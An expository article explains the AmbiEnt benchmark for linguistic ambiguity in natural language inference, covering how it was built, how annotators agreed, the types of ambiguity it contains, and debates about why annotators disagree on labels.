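# AmbiEnt and Linguistic Ambiguity in Natural Language Inference for Language Models

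## Natural language inference and the kinds of linguistic ambiguity

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Computer scientists use it to test how well a program handles the meaning of ordinary language. Most NLI datasets store a single correct answer for each pair, which is a problem when a sentence has two meanings and the answer depends on which one the reader picks. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, an English dataset for testing whether language models (programs such as GPT-4 that learn to predict text) can recognise such cases.

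### The task and its three labels

The first sentence of a pair is the premise, which the reader takes as given. The second is the hypothesis, which the reader judges against the premise. For example, the premise might be "The bakery on Mill Street closed at noon on Friday."

- Entailment (the hypothesis is true given the premise): "Nobody could buy bread there at three that afternoon."
- Contradiction (the hypothesis is false given the premise): "The bakery stayed open all day on Friday."
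- Neutral (the premise leaves the hypothesis open): "The bakery closed early because it had run out of flour."

A logician would reject the first of these, since the bakery might have reopened at two. NLI has a looser standard, roughly what a reasonable reader would infer using everyday knowledge. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) from photo captions. For each caption, they asked crowdworkers to write three new ones as hypotheses, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. They told the workers to use only the original caption and "what you know about the world". For "Two dogs are running through a field", their example of a false caption was "The pets are sitting on a couch." Some other pets could be on a couch, but the example works because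 readers assume that both sentences describe the same scene.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, extended the method to ten genres of writing and speech in the MultiNLI dataset. They asked for an entailed hypothesis that was "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise was true, although "appropriate" has no counterpart in logic.

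### Why each pair has one label

The single label began as a fix for a real problem, which is that the correct label can depend on whether two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues gave the example of a premise that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis that reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same boat, and neutral otherwise. A dataset builder who wants one correct label per pair has to choose a policy, and both options have problems. If annotators never assume a shared event, almost the only contradictions left are between broad general claims. If they always assume one, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Photo captions mostly avoided this problem because workers could assume that both sentences described the same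 picture.

For about a tenth of the pairs in SNLI, four more workers each chose a label, giving five votes including the original writer's. Any label with at least three votes became the "gold" label, the one that counts as correct. About 2% of these pairs had no majority, so Bowman and colleagues gave them a dash instead of a label and left them out of training and testing. Williams and colleagues followed the same procedure for MultiNLI's development and test sets, got no majority on 1.8% of pairs, and advised against using those pairs in standard evaluations.

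Pairs labeled with a dash account for only a small part of the disagreement. All five votes matched on 58.3% of the checked SNLI pairs and 58.2% of the checked MultiNLI pairs. In both datasets, roughly 40% of the checked pairs had a gold label that at least one person had voted against. For example, one SNLI pair has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three workers chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The gold label is neutral, and the other two votes are ignored in standard use.

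Bowman and colleagues also reported Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several annotators and corrects for chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level). It was 0.70 overall and lowest for neutral, at 0.60. They attributed the disagreement partly to the limits of crowdsourcing and partly to uncertainty inherent in the task. A majority vote can't distinguish between these causes, because a dissenting label could come from a careless worker or from a careful one who read the sentence differently. MultiNLI workers also had a small incentive to converge, because the researchers labelled 1% of the validation pairs themselves and paid a $1 bonus each time a worker's label matched theirs.

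Using one gold label per pair was reasonable, since a program's score is then the share of pairs it gets right, but it left no place to record a second defensible answer. Williams and colleagues did list lexical and syntactic ambiguity among the things a program must handle to do well at NLI. They also released the individual votes, so readers can see where annotators disagreed.

### Kinds of ambiguity

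The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes ambiguity as the property of having more than one legitimate interpretation within a language. Each interpretation is called a reading. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Sentence | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Marta left her glasses by the sink. | She left her spectacles there. | She left her drinking glasses there. |
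| Syntactic | The shop sells old maps and globes. | The maps are old; the globes may be new. | The maps and the globes are both old. |
| Scope | All the lifts are not working. | No lift is working. | At least one lift is out of order. |
| Coreference | Nadia told Ruth that she had won. | Nadia had won. | Ruth had won. |
| Figurative | The climbers are on thin ice. | The ice under them may break. | They are in a risky position. |
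| Pragmatic | Some of the guests have left. | At least some have left, perhaps all. | Some have left and some are still here. |

Lexical ambiguity occurs when a word has two senses. In syntactic ambiguity, the words keep their meanings but can be grouped in different ways. For example, "old" in "old maps and globes" can describe only the maps or both the maps and the globes.

Scope is harder to see. It concerns which of two operators, such as "all" and "not", applies to the other. It also arises with two quantifiers, as in "Every editor read a manuscript." With $E$ for editor, $M$ for manuscript and $R$ for read, the readings are

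$$\forall x\,\big(E(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(M(y) \wedge R(x,y))\big)$$

$$\exists y\,\big(M(y) \wedge \forall x\,(E(x) \rightarrow R(x,y))\big)$$

On the first reading, each editor read a manuscript, but not necessarily the same one. On the second, there is one manuscript that all of them read. The hypothesis "There is a manuscript that every editor read" is neutral on the first reading and entailed on the second, so a single label can't describe the pair. But whenever the second reading is true, the first is true as well, and according to the encyclopedia, some linguists doubt that such sentences have two readings at all. They suspect that there is one general meaning and that the shared manuscript is a special case of it.

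Coreference ambiguity is about which person or thing an expression refers to. Figurative ambiguity is between what the words literally describe and what people conventionally use them to convey. Many theorists would not count figurative or pragmatic cases as ambiguity in the strict sense. According to the encyclopedia, ambiguity would be almost everywhere if every metaphor counted, but a figurative use can become an ordinary meaning over time. For example, a "deadline" was once a line whose crossing meant death, and the word now has its own dictionary sense. Liu and colleagues use "ambiguity" broadly and include all six kinds, along with a category for other cases.

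A sentence can be ambiguous without confusing anyone. "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" can mean that the same person keeps crashing, but according to the encyclopedia, nobody is tempted to hear it that way. So anyone designing a test of ambiguity has to decide whether to count every reading the grammar permits or only the plausible ones.

### What ambiguity is not

"Tall" is vague. It has one meaning without a sharp boundary, so a man of six feet may be a borderline case. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, describes vagueness as uncertainty about what a particular term means, and ambiguity as uncertainty about how one level of representation, such as a string of words, maps onto another. Because of vagueness, two annotators might well give different labels when asked whether "He is six feet tall" entails "He is tall". Liu and colleagues discarded such pairs when they built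 AmbiEnt.

Underspecification means that a sentence leaves out detail. "My aunt is visiting" doesn't specify whether she is a mother's sister or a father's sister, but "aunt" has one meaning that covers both. This case is easy for NLI because the hypothesis "My mother's sister is visiting" needs only one label, neutral.

Linguists have several tests for telling these apart. One checks for contradiction: "That bank isn't a bank" can be true, if awkward, because the two uses of "bank" can differ in sense, whereas "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" can't be true. Another test applies one word to two things at once. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds odd, which suggests that "light" has separate senses. According to the encyclopedia, the tests work well on clear cases but need great care on disputed ones. For example, "tall" is supposed to be vague rather than ambiguous, yet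 "That man is tall but he's not tall" starts to sound possible with enough stress on the second "tall".

A speaker's intention can also be unclear even when the words are clear. Someone who gets the message "We should talk about your essay" understands the sentence but can't tell whether to expect praise or trouble.

How a word applies can also depend on the person using it. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, give the example of judging essays for "originality", which could mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. Users may not know which they want until they see the word applied. Holter and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, vagueness, underspecification and subjectivity, but grant that the boundaries are not always clear. Annotators sorting real sentences will often find some that are hard to classify.

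### Implicature

"Some of the guests have left" usually suggests that not all of them have. This suggestion is an implicature, an inference the hearer draws that the speaker can cancel without contradiction, for example by adding "in fact, they all have." Adding "in fact, none of them has" would contradict the sentence, because "some" entails "at least one" and a speaker can't cancel an entailment. Context can also cancel an implicature. If the host only needs to know whether a chair is free, the sentence no longer suggests much about the other guests.

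Readers can disagree about whether that premise entails the hypothesis "Not all of the guests have left." Those who take the premise literally would choose neutral, while those who include its implicature would choose entailment. The usual instructions don't settle which label is correct, since what a reasonable reader would infer arguably includes what speakers normally imply.

One way to describe this disagreement is that the sentence has a literal and a pragmatic reading, and both labels are right. The other follows the philosopher Paul Grice, who advised against positing more senses of a word than necessary. On his account, "some" has one meaning, and listeners infer "not all" by considering why the speaker didn't say "all". Someone who accepts this and thinks NLI should be about what sentences mean could insist that neutral is the only correct label, and the definition of the task doesn't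 rule this out.

"Half" is messier. In "Half the committee voted for the plan", the word might mean exactly half or about half, but that difference looks more like loose talk than two senses. It might also mean at least half. When a rule requires half the members for a valid vote, "half the members are here" is fine even if more have turned up. In other settings, though, "half the committee voted for it, in fact two thirds did" can sound more like a correction than a cancellation. AmbiEnt includes cases of this kind, including one where the two readings are exactly half and about half.

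### Why languages are ambiguous

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that any efficient communication system will look ambiguous so long as context carries information about meaning. They disagree with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who took ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication.

Their first argument uses Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how much information a listener needs on average to identify the intended meaning. For a set of meanings $M$ and contexts $C$,

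$$H[M] = -\sum_{m} P(m)\log P(m)$$

$$H[M \mid C] = -\sum_{c} P(c)\sum_{m} P(m \mid c)\log P(m \mid c)$$

If context is informative, it reduces uncertainty about meaning, so $H[M] > H[M \mid C]$. Suppose "run" refers equally often to a baseball score and a jog, and is used in two equally common settings. Out of context, the listener needs 1 bit of information to identify the meaning. If each setting makes one of the meanings 90% likely, the listener needs only about 0.47 bits on average. An efficient language provides only those 0.47 bits, and the setting provides the rest. This is less than the 1 bit needed out of context, so the word is ambiguous on its own.

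The second argument is about effort. If two meanings are rarely both plausible in the same context, and the word for one is easier to use because it is shorter or more common, speakers save effort by using that word for both. This assumes that listeners can work out the intended meaning with little effort, which Piantadosi and colleagues support with evidence that people use context quickly when they interpret speech.

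Unlike the first argument, this one makes a prediction that Piantadosi and colleagues could check, namely that easier words should have more meanings. In dictionary data for English, German and Dutch, shorter and more frequent word forms did correspond to more distinct words, even with the other factors held constant. Typical sound patterns had the predicted effect in German and Dutch, but a weak effect in the opposite direction in English. In a similar analysis of syllables, length did not have the predicted effect in German. The three languages are also closely related, as they acknowledge, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

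Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, calls their argument seriously flawed and says that they missed Chomsky's point, because by "language" Chomsky means a biological capacity for structured symbolic computation. That objection concerns the purpose of the capacity, so it does less to weaken the narrower claim that ambiguity causes little difficulty when context can resolve it.

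NLI pairs mostly lack context. Piantadosi and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller, who wrote in 1951 that "take" is not ambiguous in everyday speech and becomes ambiguous only when someone isolates the word. An NLI premise is usually a sentence on its own, so a reading that no listener would have noticed in the original setting can become plausible.

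## Defining ambiguity by its effect on entailment: how AmbiEnt was built

An isolated sentence can have readings that nobody would notice in conversation, so collecting ambiguous NLI pairs requires a rule for which readings count. Liu and colleagues call a pair ambiguous if plausible readings of the premise, the hypothesis or both lead to different NLI labels.

They give this definition in words. In symbols, let $R(p)$ and $R(h)$ be the plausible readings of the premise and the hypothesis, and let $\ell(r,s)$ be the correct label when the premise has reading $r$ and the hypothesis has reading $s$. The pair's label set is

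$$L(p,h) = \{\,\ell(r,s) : r \in R(p),\ s \in R(h)\,\}$$

and the pair is ambiguous when $L(p,h)$ has more than one member. Three labels allow seven non-empty label sets, and four of those contain more than one label.

### Why the definition doesn't list every reading

A more obvious approach would be to list all the readings of a sentence in a formal notation and count them. The notation would have to represent every kind of difference between readings, from word senses to implicatures, and the lists could get very long. Liu and colleagues cite a collection in which 5% of sentences have at least 650,000 possible analyses.

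That figure comes from *Regular tree grammars as a formalism for scope underspecification* (Koller, Regneri and Thater, 2008), which used 999 analyses of sentences from tourism texts. The analyses came from a large hand-written grammar of English and cover only scope ambiguity. The median sentence had 56 scope readings, 49 sentences had 650,000 or more, and the most ambiguous had about 4.5 trillion.

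Most of these readings are duplicates in meaning. For example, "a representative of a company saw every sample" has three quantifiers ("a representative", "a company" and "every sample"), which the grammar allows in five arrangements. Swapping two neighbouring "a" phrases doesn't change the meaning, so Koller and colleagues merged the arrangements that differ only in this way, leaving three. Another sentence, about putting up tents in the shelter of a hillside, had 480 formal readings but only two distinct meanings. Among the 950 sentences with fewer than 650,000 readings, the median number of distinct meanings was 8.

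Ordinary sentences can have a huge number of readings. Pinkal and Koller's (2005) lecture slides, *Semantic Theory*, give the example "But that would give us all day Tuesday to be there", for which the same grammar predicts about 65,000 readings. Müller (2025) discusses a sentence with about a trillion readings in *Highly ambiguous sentences with lots of quantifier scoipings*, a message to a linguistics mailing list. The sentence means only that a Norwegian village is the upper end of a railway line that runs down a valley to the sea. Müller guesses that much of the ambiguity arises because the grammar treats proper names as quantifiers, and he calls this an engineering problem.

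So the 650,000 figure reflects the grammar more than how ambiguous English is, but the case for a simpler definition doesn't really depend on that figure. Even eight scope meanings per sentence would be a lot for an annotator to write out, and a complete list of them would still leave out word senses and implicatures.

### From readings to a label set

One of AmbiEnt's pairs has the premise "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and the hypothesis "The cat was not hit by a car." The premise could express a worry, in which case the speaker doesn't know what happened to the cat and the hypothesis is neutral. It could also be a polite way to break bad news, in which case the cat was hit and the hypothesis is a contradiction. The pair's label is therefore the set {neutral, contradiction}.

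Each label comes with a disambiguating rewrite, which leaves only one of the readings. Here the rewrites change only "I'm afraid", which becomes "I'm worried" in the first and "I'm sorry to share that" in the second. On average, the rewrites in AmbiEnt are 2.36 words longer than the originals.

The premise "John and Anna are married" is also ambiguous. With the hypothesis "John and Anna are not a couple", the label is neutral if the premise means that both are married, possibly to other people, and contradiction if it means that they are married to each other. The rewrites add "both" for the first reading and "to each other" for the second.

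The table shows four more pairs from the dataset. In the third, the ambiguity is in the hypothesis.

| Premise | Hypothesis | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| John opened the door again. | John opened the door before. | He had opened it earlier: entailment | It had been open earlier, and he made it open again: neutral |
| Jenny and Zoe solved the puzzle. | They solved it together. | They worked jointly: entailment | Each solved it separately: contradiction |
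| The novel has been banned in many schools because of its explicit language. | The novel has not been banned in many schools. | Many schools have not banned it: neutral | It is false that many schools have banned it: contradiction |
| Patrick did not manage to leave. | Patrick tried to leave. | He tried and failed: entailment | He didn't leave, whether or not he tried: neutral |

In AmbiEnt, whether a sentence counts as ambiguous depends on the other sentence in the pair. If the hypothesis for "John and Anna are married" were "Anna is married", both readings of the premise would entail it. The label set would be {entailment}, and the pair would count as unambiguous even though the premise still has two readings. Liu and colleagues chose this definition so that every ambiguity in the dataset affects the inference label.

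This is a problem for anyone who uses AmbiEnt to test whether a program can detect ambiguity. A program that flagged "John and Anna are married" as ambiguous when paired with "Anna is married" would be right about the premise but be marked wrong. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, note that annotators sometimes agree on a label while interpreting the text differently, which a label set can't record. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses AmbiEnt to compare pairs that have several plausible interpretations with pairs that have one, although strictly speaking the comparison is between pairs with several labels and pairs with one label.

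The definition also depends on annotators knowing what a reading is. An annotator could rewrite "My aunt is visiting" as "My mother's sister is visiting" or "My father's sister is visiting", and with the hypothesis "My mother's sister is visiting" these rewrites would produce different labels. The sentence would then look ambiguous when it is only underspecified. Annotators could make almost any neutral pair look ambiguous this way, by adding a detail to the premise that determines whether the hypothesis is true. To avoid this, they have to judge whether a rewrite picks out a meaning that the sentence already had or adds new information. They can't make that judgement from the definition alone, which is one reason to use people trained in linguistics.

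### Curated pairs and the source of the rest

AmbiEnt has two parts. The smaller one has 142 pairs that Liu and colleagues wrote themselves or took from linguistics textbooks and existing NLI datasets. The first author skimmed the datasets for natural-sounding, obviously ambiguous pairs and took only a few from each to avoid repetition. "John opened the door again" comes from a syntax textbook. The pair about Jenny and Zoe comes from DistNLI, a synthetic dataset about whether people in a group act jointly or separately. The first author also chose the label sets and wrote the rewrites for these pairs.

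The other 1,503 pairs derive from *WANLI*, an earlier dataset that Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built to get more varied NLI pairs than crowdworkers tend to write. The team trained RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on MultiNLI and looked for pairs where the model's probability for the correct label varied most during training. They then gave GPT-3 a pair from the most variable quarter, along with four similar pairs with the same label, and prompted it to write new pairs of the same kind.

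GPT-3's output was uneven, so they kept only half of it. For each new pair $x_i$, they calculated

$$\sigma_i = \max_{y}\ \sigma\Big(\big\{\,p_{\theta^{(e)}}(y \mid x_i)\,\big\}_{e \in E}\Big)$$

where $p_{\theta^{(e)}}(y \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the RoBERTa model gave to label $y$ after training epoch $e$ (one pass through the training data), and $\sigma$ on the right is the standard deviation over all the epochs $E$. A high value means that the model's prediction for at least one label kept changing. The WANLI paper calls such pairs "ambiguous", but this describes the behaviour of a classifier and doesn't imply that the sentences have two meanings.

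Two crowdworkers then reviewed each remaining pair, and the finished dataset has 107,885 pairs. If the workers chose different labels, the researchers picked one of the two at random. They inspected some of these disagreements and concluded that the pairs were ambiguous rather than carelessly labeled. For example, one premise was "If you can't handle the heat, get out of the kitchen", and the hypothesis gave the same advice about pressure and situations in general. The label is entailment if the premise is read figuratively and neutral if it is read literally. WANLI kept one label for each such pair, as earlier datasets had, and Liu and colleagues encouraged others to study what this practice loses. AmbiEnt grew out of these disagreements.

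### Generating and filtering new pairs

To create new pairs for AmbiEnt, Liu and colleagues began with a random WANLI pair on which the two workers had disagreed. They grouped it with its four nearest neighbours, found by comparing the internal representations of a model trained on WANLI. These groups often shared a recognisable pattern. In one group, the premise "When I was young, I was obsessed with the supernatural" was paired with the hypothesis that the speaker no longer is, and "I would like to go to the circus" was paired with "I have never been to the circus." Both premises carry an implicature about the present.

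They gave each group to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Each prompt included the instruction to "write pairs of sentences that are related to each other in the same way". They collected five outputs for each of 21,273 prompts.

| Stage | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT outputs with a recognisable premise and hypothesis | 104,071 |
| After removing very short, identical, copied and repetitive text | 77,564 |
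| After the RoBERTa filter and rough balancing | 16,826 |
| Annotated by linguistics students | 2,616 |
| Kept by both students | 2,020 |
| Kept by the authors | 1,503 |
| With the 142 curated pairs | 1,645 |

To save the annotators' time, Liu and colleagues filtered the pairs with a RoBERTa model trained on WANLI for multilabel NLI. The model gives each label its own probability, so the three don't have to add up to 1. They kept a pair if at least two labels had a probability of 0.05 or more. For instance, a pair with 0.90 for entailment and 0.06 for neutral would pass, but it would not if the model gave neutral only 0.04 and contradiction 0.01. This low threshold makes sense when the aim is to lose as few ambiguous pairs as possible.

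To balance the labels, they then kept equal numbers of pairs for which the model's predictions above the threshold were {entailment, neutral} and {contradiction, neutral}, along with every pair that had another combination of two or three labels. The balance was only approximate because no human had labelled the pairs yet.

### Annotation and agreement

Liu and colleagues recruited 37 linguistics students at the University of Washington and paid them $20 an hour plus 5 cents per pair. Two students worked on each pair independently. They selected every label that was correct under some plausible reading, and if they chose more than one, they rewrote the pair for each label. Either student could discard a pair that was offensive or badly written. The students covered only 2,616 of the 16,826 available pairs because annotation was slow and additional pairs brought diminishing returns.

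Some of the authors then reviewed the remaining pairs together on Zoom calls over several weeks. They merged the two students' annotations of each pair, added readings that both students had missed, and discarded another 517 pairs. In all, more than two-fifths of the pairs the students saw didn't make it into the dataset.

Four of these reviewers annotated the same 50 pairs to measure their consistency. Liu and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa separately for each label, based on whether reviewers included it in the set. Kappa was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral. If neutral belonged in half of the label sets, for example, two reviewers would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they actually agreed 72% of the time.

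Neutral also had the lowest agreement in SNLI, but its low agreement in AmbiEnt may have a more specific cause. In many of the pairs, the premise suggests something that it doesn't strictly state. Adding neutral to such a pair's labels means accepting that people might plausibly have the cautious, literal reading in mind, and a reviewer who finds that reading pedantic would leave neutral out. If this explanation is right, some of AmbiEnt's label sets depend on how the group settled a matter of taste. In a later experiment, crowdworkers mostly accepted the dataset's readings when they saw them written out, although accepting a reading is easier than thinking of it.

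The authors released the dataset, its annotations and the generation code under a licence that allows reuse, so other researchers can see the students' original choices.

### What the dataset contains

Pairs with more than one label make up 35.2% of AmbiEnt, or about 579 pairs. The unambiguous pairs make it possible to test whether a program can distinguish them from ambiguous ones. Liu and colleagues set aside 100 pairs for development and use the rest for testing, since they consider the dataset too small to train on.

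The premise is ambiguous in 74.3% of the ambiguous pairs, and the hypothesis in 32.6%. Both figures include the 6.9% of pairs in which both sentences are ambiguous. Of the ambiguous sentences, 97.5% have exactly two rewrites. The annotators wrote rewrites to match labels, so a sentence may have more readings than rewrites.

To estimate how common each kind of ambiguity is, two of the authors classified a random sample of 100 ambiguous pairs.

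| Type | What differs between the readings | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | What the words literally mean and what a speaker would normally convey | 44.8% |
| Lexical | The sense of a word | 20.0% |
| Other | Anything the remaining types don't cover | 14.3% |
| Syntactic | The grammatical structure | 8.6% |
| Scopal | The order of quantifiers, or how much of the sentence a modifier applies to | 7.6% |
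| Coreference | Who or what an expression refers to | 2.9% |
| Figurative | Literal and figurative meaning | 1.9% |

A pair with more than one ambiguity could receive more than one type. The percentages fit a total of 105 labels, of which 47 would be pragmatic, 21 lexical, 9 syntactic, 8 scopal, 3 coreference and 2 figurative. Pragmatic cases are clearly the most common, but with numbers this small, syntactic and scopal cases could easily swap places in another sample. AmbiEnt probably has too few coreference cases for researchers to learn much about them, but they can use larger specialised datasets. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses 968 ambiguous and 962 unambiguous sentences built from templates.

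The boundaries between types are also uncertain. When an ambiguity fit several types, Liu and colleagues chose the first that applied in the order lexical, syntactic, figurative, pragmatic, scopal, coreference, other. They classed "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" as pragmatic, so they must not have seen two plausible senses of "afraid". But "I'm afraid" is so often used to give bad news that someone else might count this use as a separate sense, and the rule would then make the pair lexical. "John and Anna are married" is labelled lexical, but it resembles the Jenny and Zoe example, where the question is whether something is true of two people jointly or separately. Jayaweera and Dorr describe a later taxonomy that has a category for this contrast. They organise the types from several taxonomies into four groups (lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic), and suggest using AmbiEnt's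 rewrites to help annotate more data by type.

### Hard cases

During their review, the authors discarded borderline pairs that they didn't consider ambiguous. These included vague pairs, such as the one about "tall", and pairs whose label depended on the order of events. For example, "I didn't realize that I left my keys at home" could contradict "I realized I left my keys at home" or entail it, depending on which sentence comes first in the story. The label is unclear because NLI instructions don't specify how the two sentences relate in time, not because either sentence has two meanings.

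The line drawn in AmbiEnt is similar to one in Jiang and de Marneffe (2022). *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* analysed MultiNLI pairs on which annotators had disagreed and sorted the reasons into ten categories, separating uncertainty about what a sentence means from gaps in the instructions and habits of the annotators. It put unclear time reference and coreference with the gaps in the instructions, but used "coreference" for whether the premise and the hypothesis are about the same people or events. In AmbiEnt, coreference usually concerns an expression within one sentence. For example, "next December" in a sentence written in March could mean the coming December or the one after.

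Vagueness is harder to separate out. In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples, the premise says that about 40,000 people squeezed into a venue, possibly a stadium, that isn't big enough. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction, because 40,000 is a lot of people but perhaps not for a stadium. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute this to uncertainty about a word's meaning, since "many" depends on a standard that the sentence doesn't provide. If AmbiEnt's reviewers were consistent with their decision about "tall", they would probably have discarded this example.

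AmbiEnt includes another of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples, "Then he sobered", with the hypothesis "He was drunk." They ask, but don't settle, whether sobering up from alcohol and sobering up from other drugs are two meanings of the word or one meaning that doesn't specify the substance. AmbiEnt's rewrites avoid this question by contrasting sobering up after drinking (entailment) with becoming more sensible (neutral), which are easier to defend as separate senses. So how convincing an ambiguity is can depend on which rewrites the annotator writes.

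The pair about "half of all Americans" is harder to defend as ambiguous. The premise is that "nearly half of all Americans are in favor of gun control", and the hypothesis drops "nearly". The label is entailment if "half" means about half and contradiction if it means exactly half. Liu and colleagues put the pair under "other". The difference between exact and approximate numbers looks a lot like vagueness, since "about half" has no sharp boundary. The best defence is probably that people can name "exactly half" and "about half" and choose between them, while "tall" has a whole range of possible cut-offs.

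The contradiction in this pair also depends on reading "nearly half" as less than half. It is debatable whether this is part of the meaning of "nearly" or an inference that hearers draw. Two WANLI annotators had already disagreed about a similar pair, one choosing entailment and the other contradiction. Its premise was that violent crime had fallen "by almost half", and its hypothesis was that violent crime had not fallen by half.

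AmbiEnt doesn't depend on the answer to this, because it counts an implicature as a reading either way. In "Patrick did not manage to leave", the suggestion that he tried is enough to put entailment in the label set alongside neutral. A follower of Grice could accept only neutral, and would then reject a good part of the dataset's ambiguous pairs, since pragmatic cases are the largest group. They would still accept some pragmatic cases, such as the one with "I'm afraid", where the two uses differ in whether the speaker is claiming that the cat was hit.

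One argument for the broader definition is that both kinds of reading affect what people take from a text. A reader may assume from the sentence that Patrick tried to leave, and a program that can't account for that inference misses part of how people communicate. But the broader definition also means that a score on the dataset partly measures sensitivity to what speakers imply.

### What the filters do to the sample

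Linguists saw a generated pair only if the RoBERTa model's scores showed some sign of a second label. If the model gave 0.99 to one label and less than 0.05 to each of the other two, the filter discarded the pair, even if a human would have seen two readings. Finding out how many ambiguous pairs were lost this way would require annotating a sample of the rejected ones. The curated pairs didn't go through the filter, but there are few of them, and the first author picked them because their ambiguity was easy to notice.

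The filter kept pairs where a fairly small model had given some weight to a second label. The ambiguous pairs that survived may therefore be easier for similar models than ambiguous pairs in general, while the surviving unambiguous pairs may be harder because the annotators rejected a label the model had given weight to. It's not obvious how this changes a model's overall score. This matters most for the RoBERTa models that Liu and colleagues later tested on AmbiEnt, some of which they had also trained on WANLI. It's less clear that it matters for larger models with different training.

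The filter was weak at detecting ambiguity. Most of the 1,503 generated pairs that passed it and survived the review had only one label. About 29% of them (437 pairs) were ambiguous if all 142 curated pairs are ambiguous, and about 39% if none are, which is very unlikely.

Earlier steps also shaped the sample. The prompts were built around patterns on which WANLI's workers had disagreed, so kinds of ambiguity that crowdworkers rarely noticed would seldom have served as starting points. Only 15% of WANLI's pairs are contradictions, because GPT-3 was worse at imitating them, and the balancing step could only partly correct this. Some of WANLI's workers had also rewritten sentences to remove ambiguous references, but this probably had little effect, since workers revised only 3.5% of pairs. InstructGPT imitated the patterns in its prompts, so a pattern that was common there, such as a statement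 about the past that hints at the present, could become common in AmbiEnt. This may help explain the large number of pragmatic cases.

Liu and colleagues warn that AmbiEnt's mix of ambiguity types doesn't necessarily match how often each occurs in natural language, and they call for more data on naturally occurring ambiguities. A language model wrote most of the sentences, and lexical and syntactic cases together made up less than 30% of the authors' sample. *Trick or Neat* (2025) nevertheless lists AmbiEnt's ambiguity types as lexical and syntactic, which leaves out the largest group, and groups it with datasets that focus mainly on naturally occurring ambiguities.

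AmbiEnt also covers only English. Liu and colleagues note that it has few cases of morphological ambiguity, where a word form can be analysed in more than one way, and that these are very common in languages like Turkish and Finnish. Other researchers have since built ambiguity benchmarks for Chinese, including CHAmbi, which *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) cites.

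## Whether ambiguity explains why annotators disagree

Annotators can give the same sentence pair different labels, which researchers call label variation. Some researchers treat it as error to remove, and others as a range of opinion to model. Liu and colleagues built AmbiEnt on the idea that careful people can label a pair differently because they read it differently. They argue that much label variation arises this way, and that a dataset should spell out the distinct readings.

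### Three accounts of label variation

On the error account, every pair has one true label and annotators sometimes miss it. This justifies majority voting, because if five workers each independently choose the true label 80% of the time, at least three will choose it about 94% of the time. People do make plain mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators explain their labels and then, at least a month later, judge all the explanations without seeing who had written them. The annotators did not endorse 11% of their own explanations. One had chosen entailment for a pair about Jesuits in Asia because both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with either sentence.

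The distribution account starts from the fact that some disagreements persist however many people answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They took pairs from five NLI datasets and asked 50 workers to rate each one on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After discarding unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They then modelled the ratings $x$ of each pair as a weighted sum of bell curves,

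$$p(x) = \sum_{k} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

where $w_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the weight, centre and spread of curve $k$. If there were one true answer plus noise, a single curve should predict new ratings as well as several curves do. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings per pair to check. On most pairs one curve was enough, but where the model used more, the extra curves usually predicted the held-back ratings better. For 20% of pairs, a second curve had a weight above 0.2. People split, for example, over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

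ChaosNLI, which Yixin Nie and colleagues released in 2020, has 100 labels per pair. Its MNLI portion consists of 1,599 pairs on which exactly three of the original five workers had agreed. According to Weber-Genzel and colleagues, labels still varied on most of ChaosNLI's pairs when more people answered. In one pair, the premise is that a park opened in 1935 and took Corbett's name after India became independent, and the hypothesis is "The park used to be named after Corbett." Of the 100 workers, 36 chose entailment, 34 neutral and 30 contradiction. Whichever label is correct, about two-thirds of the workers chose a different one, which is probably too many to attribute to carelessness.

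Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that an NLI model should predict the full distribution of human judgements, so that its users can decide how to handle contested inferences. A practical advantage is that nobody has to work out why annotators disagree in each case.

Liu and colleagues object that a distribution of labels leaves out the reason for the disagreement. When nine workers labelled the pair about the cat and the car, seven chose neutral and two chose contradiction. The 7–2 split doesn't show that "I'm afraid" can express either worry or regret, which a writer would need to know to fix the sentence.

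Jiang and de Marneffe make a related point, which is that the same split can arise in two ways. In symbols, the share of people who choose label $y$ is

$$P(y) = \sum_{r} P(r)\,P(y \mid r)$$

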